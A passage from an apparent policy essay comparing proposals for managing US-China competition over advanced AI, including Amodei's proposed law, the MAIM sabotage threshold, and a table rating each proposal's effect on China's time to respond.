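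The law Amodei wants would also restrict much the same activity as Hendrycks and Khoja's threshold, which is meant to deter a state from starting an intelligence recursion. His law would stop companies from completing one. A law is much safer than a threat to bomb data centres, but China would need evidence that companies were obeying it and that government laboratories weren't exempt.

Amodei's plan only partly reassures China. He wants the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and welcomes their new hotline for reporting incidents, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei seeks. If Chinese leaders saw the plan as a way to make an American lead safer for Americans, they would still have strong reasons to keep copying, repairing and perhaps sabotaging.

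### The proposals compared

The table assumes that the leading state is the United States and the threatened state is China.

| Proposal | What has to go right | Effect on China's time |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (MAIM) | China spots a bid for dominance and delays it without starting a war | More time, but less if the United States sabotages Chinese AI in return |
| Resilient Equilibrium | AI progresses gradually, and both countries protect their AI industries | Less need of time, because neither gains much from attacking early |
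| AGI Rideout | The United States can rebuild its AI industry and counter new weapons quickly | Less time if only the United States does it, since sabotage becomes harder |
| American promises of restraint | China believes them despite changes in power and government | Less need of time while the promises hold |
| Limits on interceptors | The United States accepts a low limit that China can check | More time, because fewer surviving warheads are enough |
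| Limits on sensors | Each side can detect forbidden searches or software | More time, though cheating would be easy to hide |
| Shared benefits | China receives a large share without gaining threatening new power | Less need of time, mainly because racing matters less |
| Verified limits on AI | Inspectors find hidden chips, and the limits tighten as methods improve | Much more time for as long as inspections work |
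| Waits between model generations | American companies comply and the wait prevents very fast progress | More time, and possibly a smaller lag if China doesn't slow down too |
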